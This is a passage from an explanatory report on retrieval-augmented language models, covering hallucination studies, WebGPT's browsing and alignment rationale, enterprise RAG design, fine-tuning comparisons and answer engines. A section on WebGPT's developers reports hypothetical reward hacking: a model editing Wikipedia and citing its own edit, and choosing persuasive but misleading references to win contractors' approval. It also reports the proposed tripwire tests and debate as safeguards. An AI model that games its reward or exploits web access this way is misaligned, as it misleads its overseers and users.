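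One example illustrates the difference. When a user named the footballer Thierry Henry as a favourite player, BART-large replied that Henry was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. RAG-Token correctly gave his year of birth as 1977 and described him as a French coach and former player. FiD-RAG added that he was the current manager of Monaco. He had left that job, but the researchers didn't highlight this as an error because it was true when they collected their copy of Wikipedia. They were therefore judging accuracy partly by faithfulness to an old source, and a user who wanted to know Henry's present job would have got the wrong answer.

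Retrieving more text made hallucination worse. FiD-RAG's rate more than doubled when it used 25 passages instead of five. RAG-Token also hallucinated more often than RAG-Sequence. It can mix passages within an answer, which had helped it write quiz clues but can also lead it to attach one person's birthday to somebody else. With 25 passages, RAG-Token made more errors, but the usual automatic scores hid this because its replies also overlapped more with what the human had written.

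The annotators worked alongside the authors, so they may have wanted the method to succeed. To help them check each response, they were also shown the retrieved passage that most resembled it. BART-large retrieved nothing, so they could probably tell which responses came from the system without retrieval. This might have inflated the drop of almost 60 points, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

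All eight retrieval systems in the full comparison scored below BART-large for engagingness. One trailed it by only half a point, but RAG-Sequence trailed by more than 14. Shuster and colleagues called the drops slight and concluded that factuality did not seem to harm conversational ability, but their figures are less reassuring. The two systems they tested with both five and 25 passages were more engaging but less accurate with 25.

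Even this project had aims beyond truthfulness. The goal stated in its abstract was "maximizing knowledgeability while retaining conversational ability". A chatbot that made no factual claims would avoid hallucinations but would not meet that goal.

### Facebook's searching chatbot

Three months later, in July, Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021) gave a chatbot access to a search engine in *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*. They criticized ordinary models for hallucinating and for knowing nothing after the moment of training. An index of stored pages would help with hallucination, but it would soon go out of date too. A search engine already had fresh pages and drew on decades of work on ranking them.

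Their system used one model to write a search query from the conversation and another, using Fusion-in-Decoder, to read the resulting pages and write the reply. To train both, the researchers collected 9,633 conversations in which one person could search the web while chatting. That person searched in about 85% of turns, and Wikipedia accounted for less than 9% of the searches, which suggests that a Wikipedia-only index was missing a lot.

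Crowdworkers then chatted with the new system, which was connected to Microsoft's Bing, and with a BART-large model that had no search. After each reply, they ticked boxes to describe it.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Factually incorrect | 7.1% | 5.3% |
| Knowledgeable | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Consistent | 66.5% | 76.1% |
| Engaging | 69.9% | 81.4% |

The improvement in accuracy is the smallest of these. Incorrect replies fell from about 54 to 40, out of roughly 760 for each system, and a difference of that size could be chance. The chatbot did clearly improve in how knowledgeable and engaging it seemed. When asked about pizza in Princeton, it could name a restaurant and give the correct address and phone number.

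BART-large had an error rate of 7.1% here and 68.2% in Shuster and colleagues' evaluation. The main reason is probably how the replies were checked, though the training data and topics also differed. The lab's researchers judged each reply with a source in front of them, while the crowdworkers ticked boxes as they chatted and were likely to miss false statements that weren't obvious. Any claim that retrieval cuts hallucination by some percentage depends heavily on who checked the replies and what they had to check them against.

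Facebook released a chatbot that could search the internet in the same month, announcing it on July 16 in Facebook AI's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021). *BlenderBot 2.0*, a page on Facebook's chatbot research platform ParlAI, lists the work by Komeili and colleagues as one of the chatbot's foundations. OpenAI published its better-known web-browsing system, WebGPT, five months later, in December 2021. WebGPT was more elaborate, and OpenAI built it for a different reason.

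### How WebGPT browsed

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to use a simple text-only web browser. Facebook's chatbot wrote a query and received pages, but WebGPT could also follow links, go back, and search again if the results weren't useful, much like later search agents.

At each step, the software gave the model a prompt with the question, a summary of the model's past actions and the visible part of the current page. The model replied with one command, which the software carried out before sending a new prompt. The summary was the model's only memory of what it had done. For the question "What happens if you smash a mirror?", a session might run as follows.

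1. The model issues a Search command with the words "smash a mirror what happens". The software sends them to Bing and displays the results as text.
2. The model picks a result by its number, and the software opens that page.
3. It scrolls down, or uses Find in page to jump to the word "glass".
4. It issues a Quote command with a sentence from the page. The software checks that the sentence really is there, then saves it with the page's title and domain.
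5. It goes back to the results and repeats the process on another page.
6. It issues the command to end browsing and answer. The software gives it the question and the saved quotes, and it writes an answer that cites them by number.

The model could also end a session by marking the question as nonsense or controversial. If it had saved no quotes, it could not write an answer. Because the software copied each quote from a real page, the model could not invent a source, though it could still misread one.

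GPT-3 could not use this browser at first, so OpenAI hired contractors to demonstrate it. They used a version with an ordinary visual interface to answer about 6,000 questions, nearly all from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. Each demonstration took around 15 minutes. The researchers then trained the model to predict the contractors' commands and answers, a method called behavior cloning.

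A model trained to copy people is unlikely to give much better answers than they do, so the contractors also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers and chose the better one in each. Each comparison took around ten minutes, and the two jobs add up to more than 5,000 hours of work. OpenAI used 56 contractors, but five of them supplied about half the data, so those five had a large influence on the kind of answers the model learned to give.

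The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that reads a question and an answer with its references and gives the answer a score. They set up the scores so that the difference between two of them predicts which answer a person will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. If the scores are equal, it gives 50%.

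For each question, the best system had the largest version of WebGPT, with 175 billion parameters, run 64 separate browsing sessions and write 64 answers, then kept the one the reward model scored highest. Evaluators preferred this answer to one from a single session 68% of the time. The method took a lot of computation, since each session could take up to 100 actions. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, but it gave a smaller gain and added little when combined with the best-of-64 method.

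### References for the judges

OpenAI needed references mainly for the people training the model. It also mentioned that they help readers, which is how people who use an answer engine see citations.

Suppose a contractor has to choose between two explanations of how vaccines work. Both are fluent, but one contains an error that only an immunologist would notice. The contractor can spend the afternoon researching the subject or pick the answer that sounds better. If most contractors do the latter, the reward model learns to reward answers that sound right, and the language model learns to write them. References give the contractor the easier job of reading the quotes and checking whether they support each claim.

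Nakano and colleagues' contractors didn't have to do independent research and could count a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. They rated the trustworthiness of sources and marked the support for individual claims before giving an overall verdict, but could skip most of these steps in nine out of ten comparisons. Only the overall verdict was used in training. Two contractors who judged the same pair of answers agreed about 73% of the time, counting a tie as half an agreement, so the task still required considerable judgment.

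This procedure trains a model to be faithful to sources that people trust, in the hope that its answers will be factual. It seems a sensible compromise, although an answer can be faithful to those sources and still be false. Nakano and colleagues warned that the procedure rewards a model for picking references that contractors will find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this, since WebGPT tended to accept whatever a question assumed. They suggested a remedy called debate, in which models look for evidence on both sides of a claim. More capable models would probably make the problem worse, because they would be better at choosing persuasive evidence.

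### How truthful was WebGPT?

Evaluators preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, even though the model had learned to browse from those same people. They judged usefulness and coherence as well as accuracy. According to OpenAI's announcement of WebGPT, the model's answers were about as accurate as the demonstrators', so the preference must have come from something other than accuracy.

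WebGPT beat the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The researchers removed its references for this test, because Reddit answers seldom have any, and hired new contractors who had not seen the detailed instructions. They put less weight on this figure than on the 56% because many Reddit questions attract only a few hasty replies, and people who post there often want an original explanation instead of something already on the web.

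They also used TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that tempt people and models into repeating misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The difference is due to replies like "I have no comment", which count as true because they contain nothing false. GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions when its prompt encouraged caution. WebGPT almost always attempted an answer and was still truthful more often than GPT-3, though less often than people are.

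On the mirror question, GPT-3 with an ordinary prompt answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry with you. But retrieval did not always help. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of something and make a wish, WebGPT retrieved an unreliable page and answered that thought can make wishes come true.

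OpenAI built WebGPT to make GPT-3 more truthful, but neither set of questions measures how often WebGPT hallucinated. TruthfulQA mostly tests for imitative falsehoods, which a model repeats because people wrote them in its training text. Hallucinations are usually claims that nobody wrote, such as that Thierry Henry was born in 1931. Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT also hallucinated less than GPT-3, but they didn't test this directly, because contractors found it hard to spot subtle cases. They relied instead on evidence that its answers were as accurate as the demonstrators' and on the earlier finding by Shuster and colleagues.

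### What its developers worried about

The researchers' first concern was that people would trust WebGPT too much. It made fewer false statements than GPT-3 but looked more authoritative, partly because of its citations. People already tend to rely too heavily on automated advice (automation bias). If citations lead users to check fewer claims, they could end up believing at least as many false things despite the lower error rate. This was a prediction, since Nakano and colleagues did not measure how users behaved.

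The WebGPT researchers also worried about connecting a model to the live web. If a model rewarded for well-supported answers could fill in forms, it could edit a Wikipedia article and then cite the edit. No contractor would have demonstrated this, but if the model happened to do it during reinforcement learning, training would probably reinforce it. WebGPT could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links, and the researchers rated its risk as very low. For more capable models, they wanted developers to meet a higher burden of proof before allowing web access, even during training. They suggested tripwire tests to catch early any attempt by a model to exploit its access.

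These concerns are unusual for a paper on question answering, but they make more sense given why some of the team were interested in the project.

### Truthfulness as practice for alignment

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend, including systems much more capable than today's. Researchers in the field worry about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. In 2021, they could not experiment on AGI because it didn't exist.

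Jacob Hilton, one of the leaders of the WebGPT project, proposed a way around this in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022). Researchers would choose a goal that they could reach within a few years, that would produce useful alignment work along the way, and that resembled the eventual problem as closely as possible. He suggested building a useful language model (LM) that was competitive with the best of its time and rarely produced what he called negligent falsehoods.

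A negligent falsehood is a statement that the system should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. If the Tarnbrook shop's chatbot has this month's returns policy in its prompt and still wrongly promises a refund within 30 days, that promise is a negligent falsehood. If its index contains only last year's policy, and nothing indicates that the shop has replaced it, the same promise is false but the chatbot had no good way to know. Hilton regarded negligent falsehoods as a clear case of misalignment, because the model is capable of doing what people want and doesn't do it. Other falsehoods are more likely to reflect a lack of ability.

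Hilton saw several parallels with AGI. Developers would want both kinds of system to be useful enough to compete with less careful rivals, and rare failures would matter in both. Most importantly, people would struggle to judge the output. A contractor who cannot tell whether an answer about vaccines is correct faces a milder version of the problem of supervising a machine that knows far more than its supervisor. Methods that help the contractor might also help the supervisor. Hilton's provisional target was a text assistant whose unhedged claims in ordinary use were free of negligent falsehoods 99.9% of the time, and which most AI researchers could not trick into one within ten messages.

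By this standard, retrieval itself is mostly a capability. It supplies information a model lacks, and a false answer caused by missing information may not be negligent. Hilton accepted some work on capabilities that improve truthfulness, as long as it didn't become the main focus. He pointed out that retrieval let WebGPT give references, which offered a better way to check its answers. He thought retrieval was valuable to alignment largely for this reason.

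Hilton also answered the objection that WebGPT encouraged researchers to let AI systems act on the outside world. He replied that only very severe restrictions would make AI much safer, that these would greatly hinder research, and that it was better to discover problems while the stakes were low. Another objection was that companies would do the same work anyway for commercial reasons, but he doubted that a purely commercial WebGPT would have put so much effort into human feedback. He took more seriously the concern that more truthful models would be worth more money and so attract investment in larger ones. He didn't think this was a major problem, but he called for particular caution about publishing and deploying such work. Researchers argued over these points again in a dispute about WebGPT later in 2022.

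A reader of the essay raised a different problem, which was that easy methods might produce honest answers to 98% of questions and people might then conclude that alignment was 98% solved, when the remaining 2% contained all the hard cases. Hilton agreed that this could happen and that the value of the work might depend on avoiding it.

### What the researchers wanted

The acknowledgements in the WebGPT paper fit Hilton's explanation. Nakano and colleagues thank the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project, and Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, for suggesting work on factual inaccuracy in language models. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that GPT-3 tends to hallucinate and that it taught the model to browse "to address this". Hilton later told the science writer Chris Patrick, in *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*,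 that "most of the benefit of WebGPT is practice".

The paper's introduction begins instead with the observation that systems which write long answers could become one of the main ways people learn about the world, but don't yet do it as well as humans. Fabrication is discussed in any depth only near the end. The paper has 18 authors, and some may have joined the project because they wanted a better question-answering system. The alignment rationale is well documented for Hilton and those who proposed the work, but not for everyone who did it. DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow, which also learned from human feedback to support answers with evidence, were parallel efforts.

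According to *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, Hilton spent the first half of 2022 on a chat version of WebGPT, then handed it to his co-author John Schulman, and it eventually became ChatGPT. ChatGPT launched that November without WebGPT's ability to search the web.

At Facebook, the motive for using retrieval varied from paper to paper, even though some of the same people wrote them. Shuster and colleagues set out to reduce hallucination and measured it, and without that problem they would have had little reason to write their paper. Komeili and colleagues wanted replies that were both truer and more current, but they have better evidence that their chatbot was more engaging than that it was more accurate. The popular account fits the RAG paper least. Even if BART had never invented a fact, Lewis and colleagues would still have wanted higher scores on question answering and a model whose knowledge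 they could change without retraining it, and they would probably have built much the same system.

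## Why did retrieval become the usual design for company chatbots?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the chatbot could write a fluent reply to almost any question but had no information about a firm's contracts, stock or staff rules. Firms wanted equally fluent answers based on their own documents. They could not train a retriever and a generator together, as Lewis and colleagues had, because OpenAI kept the model's weights on its own servers. In March 2023, OpenAI opened the model behind ChatGPT to outside developers, who could send it text and get text back.

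That gave developers control of the prompt, which was enough to build a retrieval system. Because the model could follow written instructions, a developer could fetch a few passages with a separate search program, paste them above a customer's question and tell the model to answer from them. BART, the generator in the 2020 system, had needed training on each task first. The new model's prompt and answer together could hold only 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, so developers had to select a handful of passages rather than paste in a whole staff handbook.

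Kiela slightly overstated the case when he told Madrona that retrieval was the only way to make these closed models work on a firm's data. OpenAI already sold fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a customer's examples, for its older GPT-3 models. In August 2023, it added GPT-3.5 Turbo, which developers had been using since March. But customers still never received the models' weights, and fine-tuning proved to be a poor way to teach a model facts.

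*In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023), by Ram, Levine and colleagues, tested whether models could use retrieved passages without being trained to. As a model worked through a text, the researchers repeatedly ran a search, put the best passage in front of the text and measured how well the model predicted the next words. Retrieval helped about as much as doubling or tripling the number of parameters. The result showed that an unmodified model would use the text in front of it, though better word prediction does not necessarily mean less fabrication.

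### What the 2020 system had that company chatbots lack

In Snorkel AI's *Retrieval augmented generation (RAG)*, an October 2023 conversation, Kiela said that what people now called RAG was "almost a baseline in the original RAG paper". He meant a language model joined to a vector database, an index that stores embeddings and finds the closest ones. He thought reviewers would have rejected a paper on that alone.

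In the 2020 paper's "frozen" baseline, Lewis and colleagues froze only the retriever, which had already learned from labelled passages. They still trained BART on questions and answers for each test. Kiela later told Madrona that the baseline involved no training, which overstated its resemblance to a typical company chatbot, where nobody has trained either component on the firm's questions. The paper did not test such a chatbot, so its scores don't measure how much firms lose by skipping the training.

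In 2020, training the retriever's question encoder along with BART, instead of freezing the encoder, raised RAG-Sequence's scores by 0.8 to 3.7 points on four sets of questions and RAG-Token's by 0.8 to 9.4. Kiela argued that firms would also do much better if they trained the whole system, an approach his new company was selling. He may be right, but the generators of 2023 were far larger than BART and could follow instructions, so the 2020 gains are a poor guide to what training would add.

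Without joint training, firms also have to correct the retriever themselves. In 2020, training lowered the score of passages that made the correct answer less likely. When a company chatbot gives a wrong answer, nothing adjusts the retriever automatically, so an engineer has to notice the mistake, find the component that caused it and fix that component.

### From a hundred documents to a million

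Kiela told Madrona that the most common misunderstanding he had met was about the gap between a demonstration and a working product. People build a system that answers well from a few files, but it breaks down after a hundred documents, and they have a million. *Companies can build RAG in days* (Sayyad, 2026) describes the same experience.

Suppose a retail group with thirty brands buys Tarnbrook, the invented camping shop. Tarnbrook has a hundred help pages of about 1,000 tokens each, and the group has a million files of the same average length.

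The system first has to turn each file into plain text, a step called parsing. Web pages are easy to parse, but a scanned contract needs character recognition, and a table becomes nonsense if the software reads its cells in the wrong order. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, listed a model for this step alone, Cohere Parse, in its *Release Notes* (2026). If parsing garbles 2% of files, Tarnbrook has two bad pages that an employee can fix quickly, while the group has 20,000 and nobody knows which they are. Sayyad gives the example of a product that has three names in different documents and configuration limits in a spreadsheet that the software parsed incorrectly; a better embedding model cannot recover those limits.

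Next, the software cuts the text into passages. When OpenAI introduced its file search tool in 2024, each passage was 800 tokens by default and repeated half of the one before, so that a sentence near a cut would still appear with its neighbours. Passages of a fixed length don't follow the structure of a document. If a returns page has a table of refund periods followed by a paragraph of exceptions, and the cut falls between them, the retriever can find the table without the exceptions. Sayyad recommends cutting along headings and sections.

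Passages also lose their context. "Refunds are available within 14 days" is clear on a site with one returns policy, but in the group's index it could belong to any of thirty brands. In *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (2024), Anthropic proposed having a language model write a short note on where each passage comes from and adding the note to the passage before computing the embedding. In Anthropic's tests, the share of relevant passages missing from the top 20 results fell from 5.7% to 3.7%.

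Embedding works the same way at any scale, but a larger collection has more irrelevant passages that could outrank the right one. Tarnbrook's pages make about 1,000 passages and the group's files about 10 million. If each irrelevant passage has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring higher than the right one, an average of 0.1 will outrank it among Tarnbrook's passages, so the right one will usually come first. In the group's index, about 1,000 will outrank it, and a retriever that returns 20 passages will almost certainly miss it. Changing the embedding model also takes much more computation, because embeddings from different models are not comparable and the group would have to recompute all 10 million.

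Embeddings are weak on part numbers and error codes, which keyword search matches exactly. Company systems therefore often combine the two methods, an arrangement called hybrid search. MongoDB, a database vendor that sells a product for this, calls hybrid search the standard pattern in working systems.

One common way to merge the two lists is reciprocal rank fusion, which uses only a passage's position in each:

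score = 1 / (60 + keyword rank) + 1 / (60 + embedding rank)

Suppose an employee asks about stove valve TB-4471. The passage with that exact number comes first in the keyword search but only thirtieth by embedding, so it scores 1/61 + 1/90, or about 0.028. A general passage on stove valves comes first by embedding but doesn't appear in the keyword results, so it scores 1/61, or about 0.016, and ranks below the exact match. In Anthropic's tests, adding keyword search to the annotated passages cut the share of passages the search missed from 3.7% to 2.9%.

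Web search engines can also use links and clicks to judge which pages matter, an advantage that companies lack. Gradient Flow's *The Enterprise Search Reality Check* observes that in a firm, it is unclear whether a new document from the chief executive should outrank a five-year-old engineering policy. The answer depends on who is asking and why.

Many systems then rerank the results. The retriever computes its passage embeddings before anyone asks a question, but a reranking model processes the question and a passage together and scores the pair. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (Oche, Folashade and colleagues, 2025) describes this as more accurate but says it needs more computation. Reranking 10 million passages would be far too slow, so the system might rerank only the best hundred or so. In Anthropic's tests, reranking lowered the share of missing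 passages again, to 1.9%. A reranker cannot recover a passage that the first search left out, so it would not help with the right passage in the example above, which ranks behind 1,000 others.

Tarnbrook's help pages are public, but the group's files include salaries and legal advice. The software therefore stores a list of permitted readers with each passage and checks it against the identity of the person asking. This check should come before the ranking. If a shop assistant is allowed to read only 1% of the files, and the system picks the best 20 passages before removing the forbidden ones, it will often have none left, and the chatbot will reply that it does not know. The copied permissions must also stay current, or an employee who left the payroll department in March may still get payroll answers in April. InfoQ's *Beyond RAG* (2026) describes a component that attaches the user's identity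 and the firm's policy limits to each request, partly so that auditors can trace an answer later.

The surviving passages go into the prompt. Tarnbrook's pages seldom contradict each other, but ten passages from the group might include this year's returns policy, last year's and one from a different brand. Developers can add dates and tell the model to prefer the newest, but that fails if the newest file is a draft. Someone in the firm still has to decide which document is authoritative, because no retrieval product can do that.

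To add citations, the software typically numbers the retrieved passages, has the model write a number after each claim, and turns the numbers into links. In a small index, each link leads to the only page on the subject, but a large index may contain several copies of the same policy, only one of which is maintained, and the link may lead to any of them.

Finally, the system logs the question, passages, prompt and answer, because a wrong answer alone doesn't show what caused it. The source may have been wrong, the parser may have garbled it, or the model may have had the right passage and misused it. Sayyad advises firms to test the retriever separately from the final answer, which Amazon's RAG service allows. One employee at Tarnbrook can know every page and spot a bad result, but nobody has read a million files, so the group needs test questions for which somebody has already found the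 right documents.

### Retrieval or fine-tuning?

A firm could instead fine-tune a model on its documents and skip the index. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared fine-tuning with retrieval using multiple-choice questions about events after the models' training had ended. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Version of Mistral 7B | Correct answers |
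|---|---|
| Original model | 48% |
| Fine-tuned on the articles | 50% |
| Fine-tuned on several paraphrases of the articles | 59% |
| Original model with retrieval | 88% |
| Fine-tuned on paraphrases, with retrieval | 83% |

Fine-tuning the model on the articles taught it almost nothing it could use, and rewording them helped only somewhat. The test favoured retrieval because the researchers wrote the questions from the same articles that the retriever searched, but a firm can't be sure that its index contains the answer.

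Mistral 7B was also a small open model. In *FineTuneBench* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou tested what a firm would actually buy, the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sold for their closed models. After training on new facts, the models answered reworded questions about them correctly 37% of the time on average. The figure fell to 19% when the new fact had to replace one the models had already learned. Tarnbrook's change from 30 days to 14 is this kind of replacement.

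Fine-tuning on new facts may even increase fabrication. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, reports that a model learned unfamiliar facts slowly and, as it learned them, gave more wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly. All three studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and current models may learn facts better.

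Accuracy aside, fine-tuning ties a firm's knowledge to one model, and firms change models often. In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, Marshall (2026) describes an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of their companies had replaced the model in a working system. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% found the swap almost effortless. A firm that had fine-tuned its old model would also have to fine-tune the new one, whereas a firm that uses retrieval can keep its index.

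Access control is harder still. Because weights have no access permissions, the firm would need a separate fine-tuned model for each group of readers.

Fine-tuning is useful for tasks such as teaching a model a firm's tone or a fixed report format. Kiela told Snorkel AI that he expected a mixture of the two, with retrieval supplying the company's data and fine-tuning adapting the whole system to its task.

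### Why not paste in everything?

The limit of 3,000 words did not last. In February 2024, Google announced a version of Gemini that could process a million tokens at once, so a firm with a modest set of documents could put all of them into every prompt. The model then receives the whole text, which avoids the risk that a retriever will miss a passage or that splitting the documents will separate a table from its exceptions.

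The drawback is cost, because the model has to process the documents again for each question. Kiela compared this to rereading a whole Harry Potter book to answer one question about it. Tarnbrook's pages come to 100,000 tokens. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, each question would cost 20 cents, compared with 0.3 cents for a 1,500-token prompt containing ten retrieved passages. At 1,000 questions a day, the daily cost would be $200 instead of $3. Providers discount recently processed text, and a 90% discount would reduce the $200 to about $20, which a shop might be willing to pay to avoid maintaining a retriever.

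In its post on retrieval, Anthropic advised developers to put all their documents in the prompt if they had fewer than 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. Tarnbrook on its own would not need retrieval. Its new owner does need it, because a million files of 1,000 tokens each come to a billion tokens, a thousand times the limit of that version of Gemini.

Tests of accuracy have given mixed results. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* that pasting in whole documents gave better answers than retrieval with all three models they tested. But the two methods gave the same answer to more than 60% of questions, so the researchers had the model try the retrieved passages first and read the full text only if it judged them insufficient. This kept most of the accuracy and cut the cost by 65% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 39% for GPT-4o.

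*LaRA* (2025), by Li, Zhang and colleagues, compared retrieval with whole-text prompts on eleven models and found no overall winner. Whole texts did slightly better at 32,000 tokens and retrieval did slightly better at 128,000, but the result also depended on the model and the kind of question. Newer models handle long prompts better, which should favour using whole texts, though the kind of question will still matter. Kiela advises firms to use retrieval for specific questions, such as what Meta spent on research in one quarter, and to put the whole document in the prompt when they want a summary.

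### Who sold it

Developers could use ready-made code for these steps. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Harrison Chase released LangChain, a free code library for building applications on language models. It included tools for loading files, splitting them up, searching them and assembling the prompt. In August 2026, its Python package had about 255 million downloads a month, though such counts include automated systems reinstalling the same software, and many people now use LangChain for things other than retrieval.

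In March 2023, OpenAI published code that let ChatGPT search a firm's documents. That November, it added a retrieval tool to its service for developers. The tool, which became "file search" the following year, automatically split, embedded and searched documents. Microsoft, Google and Amazon launched competing products during 2023 for firms that already stored their data with them.

These built-in tools have taken business from the specialists. In a 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, 40% of respondents used OpenAI's file search and 38% used Google's Vertex AI Search, and both were more widely used than any separate vector database. Yet 36% said they intended to keep standalone tools rather than rely on one provider for everything. Many firms seem to want independence from the big providers but to use their tools anyway for convenience.

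Two of the RAG paper's authors joined the business. One of them, Patrick Lewis, went to Cohere in 2022. According to TIME's *Patrick Lewis* (2024), he worked there on systems that cite their sources and hoped that eventually "the entire world could be with footnotes". Cohere sold separate models for embedding and reranking. It later added North, which searches a company's documents and uses what it finds to carry out tasks, according to Sacra's *Cohere shifts to enterprise retrieval*. Hemmadi (2025) reported that Cohere hired Joelle Pineau as chief AI officer in August 2025. She had led the Facebook research organization where the RAG team worked.

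Kiela founded Contextual AI with Amanpreet Singh in 2023 to sell an approach he thought other firms were missing, which the company called RAG 2.0. According to AI Engineer's *Forget RAG Pipelines*, the company trained the retriever and the language model together, as in the 2020 paper, and its customers included Qualcomm and HSBC. In May 2026, Google DeepMind agreed to hire Kiela and more than 20 of his researchers and to license the technology. Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) put the price at roughly $100 million, while a source told Reuters it was between $80 million and $90 million.

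Joint training has not displaced the simpler design, probably for practical reasons. A firm can assemble the simpler system in days, replace any part of it and use whichever closed model is best that month. To train the parts together, the firm needs access to a model's weights, a collection of its own questions and answers, and people who know how to use them.

### How many firms use it?

Nobody has a reliable figure, because most of the counts come from companies with something to gain.

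Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and the vector database company Pinecone, runs the best-known survey. For the report by Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), an independent research firm questioned 495 decision-makers at American companies in November 2025. Prompt design was the most common way of adapting a model, followed by RAG, while fine-tuning remained niche. Only 16% of the larger companies' systems were agents that planned their own steps and adapted to the results. All the respondents worked at companies that already used AI, so the survey cannot show what share of all companies use retrieval.

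Menlo's 2024 survey put RAG at 51%, up from 31% in 2023. The blogger Varga, who quotes that rise, also notes that only 9% of models in production were fine-tuned. He cites another 2024 survey, by the software vendor K2View, in which 86% of organizations said they were adding RAG to their models. The gap between 51% and 86% probably has more to do with who was surveyed and how the question was worded than with how firms behave.

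*The retrieval rebuild*, which draws on VentureBeat's monthly surveys in early 2026, reports that 22% of respondents had no RAG system in production, which would mean that most of the others had one. The share planning to adopt hybrid search rose from about 10% to 33% within the quarter. But each month's survey had only 45 to 58 respondents, so a few people could change either figure by several points.

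Spending figures do not measure the use of retrieval either. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that companies spent $177 billion on deploying AI that year, more than four times the previous year's total, but this covers every use of AI. Of the $37 billion counted in the 2025 report, $19 billion went on applications, $12.5 billion on access to models and only $1.5 billion on the software that stores, retrieves and coordinates a company's data. Some of the applications presumably use retrieval too, so the $1.5 billion does not measure total spending on it.

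By 2025, probably between half and four-fifths of companies that had deployed language models used RAG, far more than used fine-tuning.

### What a wrong answer can cost

Vendors often sell retrieval as protection against errors. Couchbase, a database company, tells customers worried about privacy and hallucination that they need to understand and deploy RAG. A small Canadian case shows why even a firm with no particular interest in truthfulness might worry about false answers.

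In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But Air Canada did not give the discount for trips already taken. The airline refused his claim, so he took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

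In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

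Air Canada's chatbot may not have used a language model, so the case is not evidence about how such models behave. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT came out. Someone could have scripted the wrong reply. But the ruling did not depend on the technology, and a company whose language model invents a refund policy could face the same claim. The sum was trivial for an airline, but a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to every customer who asks.

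A link to the source did not protect Air Canada either. The chatbot's reply had linked to the page with the correct policy, and the airline argued that Moffatt could have read it there. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

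## How do answer engines work, and what do they do to the pages they draw on?

An answer engine draws on pages from the open web that other people write, many of them for money. The company that runs the engine cannot correct mistakes in those pages, as Air Canada could on its own website. It also competes with the people who write them for readers, because someone who has read the answer has less reason to visit the pages it came from.

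### From a question to a cited answer

AI Mode is the version of Google's search engine that answers in a conversation. To explain it, Google has used a question, quoted by the search consultant Marie Haynes, about how sleep tracking differs between a smart ring, a smartwatch and a tracking mat.

Some answer engines first decide whether to search. In ChatGPT, OpenAI leaves this to the model, which will normally search for last night's football scores but not for help with a cover letter. Users can also switch search on themselves. With AI Overviews, Google always runs the search and decides whether to put a written answer above the links. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of the product, quotes Google's two conditions for showing an answer. It must add something to the ordinary results, and Google must have "high confidence in the quality of the responses", though outsiders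 can't check how Google measures either condition.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, reports that Google produced an AI summary for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of those with ten words or more. The figure was 60% for searches that began with a question word such as "what" or "why".

Next, the system splits the question, a step Google calls query fan-out. It might search separately for how accurately rings detect sleep stages, how long watches last on one charge, and what reviewers think of mats. Nikola Todorovic, who works on Google Search, said on a company podcast covered by Search Engine Journal that AI Overviews and AI Mode run such searches in parallel and combine the results into one answer. Microsoft described something similar when it launched its Bing chatbot in 2023. Splitting the question changes which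 pages matter, because a review that covers only mats would rank poorly for the full question but could rank first for one of its parts.

The system then fetches and ranks pages for each search. Google can use its existing index. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, the only technical requirements for a page to appear as a supporting link are that Google has indexed it and could show it in ordinary results with a snippet, the preview text below a link. OpenAI and Perplexity, a smaller company that makes only answer engines and related products, started without such an index. They run their own crawlers, programs that collect web pages, and have also relied on results from other search companies.

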